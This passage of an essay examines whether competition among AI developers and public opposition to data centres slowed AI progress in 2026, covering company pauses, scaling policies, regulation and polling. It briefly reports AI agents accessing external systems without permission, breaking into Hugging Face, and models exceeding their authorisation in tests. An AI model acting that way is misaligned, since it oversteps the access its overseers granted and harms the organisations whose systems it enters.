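AI companies compete on price. The price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024, according to figures from the research firm Morningstar cited by Yeni Şafak. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, models with published weights processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13 per cent in April, but Anthropic still received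 nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers evidently use cheap models for most of their work and pay heavily for the best ones, so a developer that falls behind loses the most profitable part of the market first.

Anthropic has also ordered chips for a much larger business than it has today. Since late 2025 it has committed to paying at least $417 billion for computing, regardless of its sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity under their agreements is ready. That is more than half of what Anthropic earned in an average month of the third quarter.

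Anthropic is in no danger of running out of money soon. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its shareholders also have unusually little power to hurry it. The company must balance their financial interests against a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Trustees with no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic's leaders can therefore choose to slow down. But they would have to explain to investors, staff and chip suppliers why the planned growth was not coming, and the company warns in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

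### Competing on safety

Companies also compete for staff and customers who care about safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

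There is some evidence that competition spreads safety commitments among AI companies. After Anthropic published its first policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within nine months. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and OpenAI quickly promised to match it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes both promises but reports that neither company has given evaluators everything it offered, because each has trade secrets to protect from competitors.

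Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to have this influence, and so pushes its rivals to build more capable models as well as safer ones. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He argues the race to the top is worth it, but nobody can observe how quickly or carefully companies would have developed AI without Anthropic.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

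The Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was Anthropic's most important attempt to set an example. It sorted models into levels of danger, much as laboratories sort germs, and required stronger safeguards at each level. If a model's abilities outran the safeguards, Anthropic was to stop training more capable models until the safeguards caught up.

The promise had exceptions from the start. The first version allowed for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. The October 2024 revision went further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

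Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The old pledge let it continue without them only if a careless rival gave it a reason to. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promises to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It will hold back a dangerous model only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

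Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. In the terms of the worked game, this means that one more racer adds little danger and that a developer loses a lot by falling behind. The position is coherent, but it creates a problem if every developer adopts it. At most one company can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does, so all of them would be free to carry on. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close race is also when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. A follower could also release the leader from the duty to pause by catching up.

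Some revision was always likely. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared commitments like Anthropic's to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a company tries out and improves, and argued that waiting for a mature science of AI risk could take decades. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company soon after he wrote this. His argument justifies changing a rule that measures the wrong thing, and Anthropic said that tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. It is a weaker defence of removing the pause itself, because a commitment that a company can revise when it becomes expensive offers little protection against commercial pressure.

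Anthropic gave competition as a reason for the change, so the change is good evidence that competition affects what companies will promise. It is weaker evidence that competition affects what they do, because in the same month Anthropic began holding back Mythos, its most capable model, and did not release it until June. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

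### The delays of 2026

OpenAI slowed down after its agents accessed external systems without permission. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and in September it stopped most work with its most capable models after another incident. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

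Meanwhile, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) had called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was getting much better at building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. But he argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could now greatly reduce the danger. The essay directs readers to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but says that pacing does not mean halting training.

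The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon agreed with him. On 16 September TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that none of them had said which model they would delay as a result. Within two weeks OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier model's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and adopted a waiting period before it uses a new model to help build later ones.

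| Step | Length | What stopped | Cost to the company | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | General release | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Sales of other Claude models |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | Reinforcement learning for models close to release | No figure published | ChatGPT, and preparations to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
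| OpenAI's September pause | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | A "real competitive cost", in OpenAI's words | Sales of released models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | Public release | Sales of the new model | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | At least six weeks, to January | Pre-training of the next frontier model | About half of a three-month lead, if nothing offsets it | Smaller research projects, and the release of two models on 9 November |
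| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier | Use of that model in research on more capable ones | No figure published | Safety and security research |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the six-week pause to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. These transfers may matter more than the pause itself, because they change what the company can do after it ends.

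Outsiders cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in its prospectus, that it had delayed pre-training for more than a month. The disclosure makes the delay more believable, since a false statement in a prospectus is a legal risk, but it also means the essay presented an existing decision as news.

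Six weeks is also small compared with the acceleration that worries Amodei. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. At that speed, a company that stopped work for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before the speedup (46/52 × 2 ≈ 1.8).

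### OpenAI's proposal

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI also wants developers to show adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

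OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word in a passage of *N* words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. A more serious weakness is that a limit on perplexity alone would miss much of the recent progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

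The statement did not delay any model, and Altman himself called the limits "a high-level idea". But OpenAI also says in it that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, a commitment that would be very expensive to keep. OpenAI does not specify who would decide that a model had reached that point.

### Why did the companies hold back?

One explanation is that the incidents hurt the companies that caused them. A developer normally bears only a small part of the harm its models might do to the world, but when its own agents break into other people's computers, it immediately faces angry customers and official investigations. OpenAI's pauses fit this explanation well, because each followed an incident and covered the kind of work that had caused it. Google's behaviour also fits, since it had not suffered the same public embarrassment and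 released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

This explanation fits Anthropic less well. Amodei says that no actual or suspected incident prompted the delay in pre-training, and the company began holding back Mythos five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and Amodei wrote in September that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The incidents may have influenced him without directly causing the delay.

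A second possibility is that only the leading companies are in a position to delay. Anthropic expects this in its new policy, and when the company was deciding to delay, it had plenty of cash and its best model was at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. If chips are scarce, delaying pre-training may even bring in some money in the short run, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers.

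When news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 had already overtaken GPT-6 Astra on that index, though OpenAI still led on other measures. Meta, which was further behind, also delayed a model over safety and security, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Companies have an obvious reason to attribute delays to safety, so Meta's delay is weak evidence. OpenAI's is stronger because admitting that a model exceeds its authority is bad publicity. A clear lead therefore makes delay easier, but companies without one have delayed too.

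The third explanation is that companies want binding rules so that rivals cannot profit from their restraint. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Their statements support him. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would admit evaluators on its own but pace frontier development only if the whole industry did. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research, a process Amodei wants the law to slow.

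The companies' wish for rules explains why they proposed them better than it explains why they delayed some of their own work. A company certain that its rivals would exploit any restraint should call for a law and keep racing until Congress passed one, but Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed work before then. They may have hoped to make their proposals more credible, or they may have thought the danger was large enough to justify a small sacrifice whatever their rivals did. The second explanation fits the size of the sacrifices, since each company stopped particular work for weeks or months and neither gave up its competitive position.

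Investors may also have punished restraint less than the companies feared. Martin reports that AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's first essay, but Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of his second. Tech Trenches warns against reading much into this rise, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its share indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Still, the price would be unlikely to have risen so far if investors had considered the delay a disaster.

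### Would rules protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the companies want rules in order to keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam made a similar charge against Amodei's second essay. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that developers with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut others out. He also asks who would oversee officials with the power to switch AI off.

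If complying with a new law cost every developer $100 million a year, for example, that would be about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of early 2026, but more than twice its revenue in 2023. If such a law had applied in 2023, Anthropic might never have become a rival to OpenAI.

The critics also have some evidence about Anthropic's lobbying methods. UA.News reports that in October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and that one of its leading lobbyists then promised to revise it. One point in dispute was whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei now argues that federal rules should set a minimum, that states should mostly be free to go further, and that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to take these positions.

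Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judges that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in the danger. But a sincere company can still write rules that happen to suit it. The economist Alex Tabarrok offers a better reply to the charge of regulatory capture, summarised by UA.News. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public and much of the public distrusts the industry.

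The best way to judge whether a rule would protect the leading AI companies is to look at which companies it would hurt. Amodei wants every developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. This would hurt the leader most and give followers time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to protect a leader. Licences, audits and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they would favour the leaders unless the law exempted models well behind the frontier. Even then, the cost of chips would probably keep out more newcomers than the cost of compliance.

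### Changing the rules of the race

In Dafoe's theory, competitors may be able to change the rules they compete under, most easily when they are subject to the same law. The five American developers are in much the same position as the French bakers of 1919, because one legislature could stop them all. If Congress is willing to act, their claim that competition leaves them no choice is therefore true at most of a single company acting alone, not of all five together.

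They could not easily do the same by private agreement. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators. He also wants it to slow recursive self-improvement and to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards. OpenAI asks for shared standards but does not explain what the government's role should be or what should happen to a company that breaks them.

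The proposed waiting period shows how a common rule could limit a race without ending it. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Suppose that each generation of models helps to build the next, that building one takes *B* days, and that the law imposes a wait of *W* days before the new model can start work on its successor. The number of generations in a year is then

365/(B + W)

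If building a model takes 120 days, a 90-day wait between models cuts the number a company can build in a year from about 3 to 1.7. If AI one day reduces the building time to 10 days, the same wait cuts the number from about 36 to fewer than 4. The rule therefore slows companies less while people still do much of the work than it does once self-improvement becomes fast.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much weaker. If each generation took 10 days to build, the wait would still allow about 15 generations a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate and considers a case in which self-improvement runs through six more generations of Claude. The wait would then add at most 84 days, while a legal wait of 90 days would add at most 540 days, or about a year and a half.

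The difference between 14 and 90 days roughly measures how much further Anthropic says it would go if its rivals had to follow. Even the 90-day wait would depend on definitions that companies have a reason to stretch. A developer could call a new model a minor improvement, release many small advances that each fell below the threshold, or describe capabilities work as safety work. Evaluators inside the company could catch some of this, but only if they could see the experiments it most wants to hide from competitors.

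## Is political and public opposition slowing AI?

A legal waiting period for new models would need an act of Congress, and Congress is more likely to pass one if voters want it. American voters are uneasy about AI, and opposition could slow the training of models, the construction of data centres, the release of models to the public, or their use by firms. So far there is evidence of delay only for some data centres and a few products, and hardly any for training.

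### What people tell pollsters

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Ten per cent were more excited than concerned, and respondents could also say they felt both equally. The question measures general feeling about AI, and respondents give up nothing by answering it.

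Gallup asked 3,128 adults that spring to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Four-fifths chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. But most respondents also wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so the result doesn't show how many would accept falling behind China.

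Public opinion has moved fastest on data centres. In an August 2026 poll by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research, 75 per cent of Americans said they would oppose one near where they live, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). A year earlier, they had been roughly split. The poll question was about nearby data centres, though, and someone who objects to one may still use a chatbot every day.

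Other polling suggests that public concern extends beyond data centres. NDTV (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84 per cent saw AI as a threat to American workers and 73 per cent thought technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society. None of these figures shows that AI development has slowed.

### How many data centres have opponents stopped?

Local opponents have stopped some projects. In October 2026 Amazon gave up plans for four data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, which already has more of them than anywhere else in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*. Amazon and the county disagreed about the company's legal rights, but Amazon preferred a deal to a lawsuit.

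National totals are less certain. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition, while Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) also includes delays. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives a lower count from a third tracker, Relae. The table adds 2025 figures from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) and Fortune (2026), and second-quarter 2026 figures from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

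| Period | Tracker | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts (GW) |
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | – | $130 billion |
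| July to September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap News's total for the same three months is twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks even this figure is too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost. The trackers do agree that opponents stopped much more in 2026 than in 2025. Heatmap finds that about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were cancelled.

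Even a perfect count would overstate the effect on AI, because developers pursue more sites than they need and may build elsewhere if a county refuses a data centre. They already hold land for an estimated 272 GW, according to Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026), a note by an analyst at the energy data company Enverus. He expects them to look for more sites as approvals get harder, so the list of proposals could grow because projects are failing.

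Some local attempts to block data centres have also failed. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later, Fortune reports. Hill County, Texas, imposed a one-year ban on data centres in its rural areas but withdrew it after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

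Construction starts are better evidence than cancellations, since they show what developers build. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images to record when developers lay foundations and erect steel. Developers started 8.4 GW between July and September, 28 per cent less than in the previous quarter but 55 per cent more than a year earlier. In October they started another 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly total on record. Three buildings made up more than a third of that, so if developers had started them a few weeks earlier, the quarterly decline would have been about half as large.

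Opposition may have contributed to the dip, but so may shortages of turbines, workers or grid connections. Still, 58 GW of data centre capacity was under construction, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating. Developers are building on a larger scale than ever before while facing the strongest opposition so far.

### The Texas pause

Statewide pauses are a bigger threat to developers than local bans, because developers can't avoid them by moving to the next county. Maine's legislature came within one House vote of passing the first statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports.

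Texas matters more because developers plan to build so much there. In August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped approvals for new data centres to connect to the state's grid while officials audited them. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing their permits too. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, campaigners then noticed that the regulator was still approving some construction permits, and the regulator had to shut down its automated filing system to stop this.

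Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a longer pause. Two weeks later, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that the regulator was issuing permits again. Within days the regulator had approved 2.9 GW of gas plants for data centres that will generate their own power, according to Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. Another 6 to 10 GW could follow before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. SpaceX began installing turbines at one site before it had a permit.

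The permit pause lasted about eight weeks, and the possibility of another has given developers a reason to hurry. The pause on grid connections was still in force in early December, and the audit was due on December 10.

A longer pause could hurt some AI companies much more than others. South of Dallas, a developer is building a campus for Anthropic that needs 1,600 megawatts from its own gas plant, but it has a permit for only about 490. Cleanview sees no way for the developer to get the second permit it needs before Abbott leaves office. The company behind the gas plant for a large OpenAI campus will probably get its permit in time. A pause that treats every applicant alike can still change which company leads in AI, depending on which projects have their permits.

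The expected national delay is small. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW. If pauses continued for another year, the United States would have about 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177. The consultancy expects developers to add 121 GW from 2027 to 2030, or about 30 GW a year, so a 7 GW shortfall is roughly twelve weeks of building.

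Ordinary construction problems cause longer delays than that. Rystad Energy finds that slow construction already pushes nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. In December 2025 Oracle delayed some of the data centres it was building for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials, according to Heatmap News' *AI's Stumbles Are Tripping Up Energy Stocks*.

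### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took seven Senate seats, at least 39 House seats and five governorships from the Republicans, according to *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026). Two days later the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy share index, fell 5.56 per cent. *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ, puts the loss at more than $2 trillion and attributes it to fear that Democrats would crack down on AI and data centres.

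The result reflected more than voters' views on AI. Many voters were angry with President Trump about the war in Iran and the price of fuel. Singh's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble* cites a CNBC poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres an important or major issue in their choice, and 65 per cent of those voted for a Democrat for Congress. Some of those Democratic voters would have voted the same way anyway.

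Local ballots give clearer evidence because they were only about data centres. Morning Energy reports that voters backed limits in 44 of 45 such votes, with median support of about 77 per cent both in counties Trump won in 2024 and in those he lost.

The fall in shares reflects investors' fears, which may prove wrong. Investors already doubted whether AI would earn back what companies spend on it. But on the day after the vote, shares in the largest cloud companies had held up because investors bet that slower construction would restrain the companies' spending, according to CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*. If that explanation is right, those companies had been spending more than their shareholders wanted because they feared their competitors, and a limit on all of them might have benefited shareholders.

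Analysts mostly expect little change before 2028, because many of the data centres due by then are already under construction. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) make this argument in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) agrees but is more pessimistic about later projects. CNA reports that the bank UBS thinks pauses could put about 30 per cent of the capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Morgan Stanley expects about 5 GW of capacity to slip to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

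| Forecaster | Projects due before 2028 | Projects due in 2028 or later |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | About three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 20 leading states in 2027 is under construction | Developers have not started most of the 62.2 GW due in 2028 |
| UBS | – | About 30 per cent of 2028 additions could be at risk |
| Morgan Stanley | – | About 5 GW opens a year late |
| Rystad Energy | About half of the capacity planned for 2027–28 is under construction or has a roof | Most delayed capacity opens by the end of 2030 |
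| ABI Research | The 70 GW under construction mostly goes ahead | 276 GW in planning faces most of the risk |

UBS and Morgan Stanley disagree less than they seem to, because UBS estimated how much capacity a pause could affect, while Morgan Stanley estimated how much would arrive late. If SemiAnalysis is right about 2028, UBS's 30 per cent would be about 19 GW, nearly four times Morgan Stanley's figure.

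The larger figure would be reached only if governors kept their promises for a long time. Nine states, which together have 41 per cent of planned capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, according to Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*. Most of these governors want the pause to last only until new rules are ready. In Texas and Ohio, Republicans still hold at least one chamber of the legislature, so the governors will have to negotiate with them to pass those rules.

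Higher costs may outlast the pauses. From January, Virginia will require large new electricity customers to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt as security, Rystad Energy reports. For a 1 GW data centre, that could be $1.5 billion, which will be hard for developers without a customer to pay but not for Google or Microsoft.

### Is anyone training models more slowly?

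No U.S. federal law limits how large a model a company may train or how fast, and opponents have not stopped any known training run. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were the companies' own decisions, though public anger may have made their leaders more cautious.

Opposition could still slow training by limiting compute, though mostly after 2028, and companies have strong reasons to avoid such limits. Morning Energy estimates that a finished data centre with its chips installed but no power costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt for each idle year. That is at least $8.4 billion a year at 1 GW, which explains why developers build their own gas plants instead of waiting for the grid.

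If local opposition caused a shortage of compute, companies could also keep training on schedule by limiting service to customers. A developer short of compute has to choose between training its next model and running its current one for customers, and a developer afraid of falling behind may protect training. The first effects of the shortage would then be higher prices or tighter limits for users.

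Data centre construction could also slow for financial reasons. Economists at Capital Economics expect investment to slow because AI companies would need around $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify the spending, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). If construction does slow in 2028, it will be difficult to separate the effect of voters' opposition from that of disappointing profits.

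### American laws and the release of models

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in 2026, would go much further than a local ban. It would stop the construction of new data centres until laws protected the public from the dangers of AI. The bill has not got beyond committee. Even with their new majority, the Democrats will hold at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats, short of the 67 needed to override a presidential veto.

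The Ratepayer Protection Act has better prospects. It would require regulators to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades, and a House committee approved it 52 to 0 in July, according to Jefferson Public Radio. It would remove one of the main complaints against data centres, so it might help developers build them.

States have passed laws on the models themselves. California's, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Neither requires companies to get approval before releasing a model, and both are milder than the bills legislators first passed. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York's legislature voted in 2025 to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but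 Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

Illinois has had a more direct effect on a narrower product. In August 2025 it banned AI from providing therapy, and the makers of Ash, a therapy chatbot, blocked users in the state. Since January 2026 Illinois has also barred employers from using AI that discriminates and required them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. Rules like these can delay or prevent a particular use, but they don't stop companies from selling the underlying model.

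In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, saying that American companies in a race with adversaries should not have to deal with fifty sets of rules. Congress had been less willing to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, even though rivalry with China was no weaker then.

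The White House Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty, and nobody has delayed a model because of it. Still, the accord shows that by September 2026 public concern was strong enough to make Trump want an agreement to sign, though he had rejected guardrails earlier that month.

The clearest delays in release have come from Europe's data protection law. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's regulator raised questions about privacy. Meta launched its assistant in the United States in September 2023 but not in the EU until March 2025, because the same regulator had asked it to stop training on Europeans' posts. During these delays of four and eighteen months, the companies continued to develop their next products.

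### Does competition weaken Europe's rules?

The EU is a useful test because it passed a strict law, the AI Act of 2024, and then came under heavy pressure to relax it. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or help run medical devices.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under EU law since August 2025, and those whose models are trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. These powers over release are stronger than any that an American regulator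 has, but four months is too short a time to show whether the Commission will use them against a leading model.

A package of amendments called the Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Most were due to apply in August 2026 and were moved to December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products were moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

Officials gave two reasons for the delay. The first was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. The second was competition. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer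 Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay. A Commission spokesman rejected the request, saying "There is no stop the clock," but the Commission proposed the delay four months later.

Competition probably affected how much the EU conceded, even if it was not the only reason for the new dates. The Commission presented the package as a way to make European business more competitive, and the amendments also cut paperwork unrelated to the missing standards. Those missing standards would have been a good reason for delay even if Europe had no rivals.

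The EU relaxed the high-risk duties, which fall on thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers. It left in place the Commission's powers over the most powerful general-purpose models, where the duties fall mainly on American companies. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, in response to public outrage. Competition weakened the rules that Europeans thought were hurting their own companies. The EU had treated GM crops in a similar way, keeping them out of its fields but letting in the feed its pig farmers needed.

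The delay is therefore moderate evidence for Dafoe's theory, since the rules have only been postponed so far. A second postponement would be stronger evidence, because the standards should be ready by 2028. The high-risk rules also concern how organisations use AI, so the delay does not speed up the training of frontier models.

### Slow adoption by firms

If AI spreads slowly through the economy, opposition may have little to do with it. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of a large sample of American businesses, fewer than 4 per cent used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 10 per cent did two years later. The bureau then asked about use in any part of the business, which raised the figure at once. About a fifth of firms said yes in 2026, but part of the increase came from the change in the question.

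Large companies use AI much more, but often in a limited way. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88 per cent of organisations used AI regularly in at least one part of their work. Nearly two-thirds had not begun to expand its use across the organisation, and only 39 per cent reported any effect on their profits.

When the Census Bureau asked firms that did not plan to use AI why not, most said that it did not apply to their business. They may be mistaken, since many factory owners in 1900 would have said the same about electric motors, but their answer is about usefulness and can be explained without a public backlash or a new law.

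Europe is a better comparison, because the same AI Act applies throughout the EU. In 2025, 42 per cent of Danish firms with ten or more employees used AI, compared with 5 per cent in Romania, according to the EU's statistics office. A shared law cannot explain this eightfold difference, which is probably due mostly to skills, income and the kinds of business in each country.

Worker opposition has restricted the use of AI in some workplaces. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, Hollywood's writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work. The writers had a strong union and could stop production, but most office workers don't have that power. Where workers lack it, a slow rollout is more likely to mean that the employer has not yet found a use for AI.

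A firm that holds back because AI makes too many mistakes will adopt it when the next model makes fewer, so this brake on adoption weakens as the technology improves. But a law or union contract that restricts AI stays in force until somebody changes it, however good the models get.

### Does AI meet the conditions for a successful backlash?

The cases of nuclear power, GM crops and supersonic airliners suggest six conditions that help opponents slow a technology. AI data centres meet several of these conditions, but models that have already been built meet far fewer.

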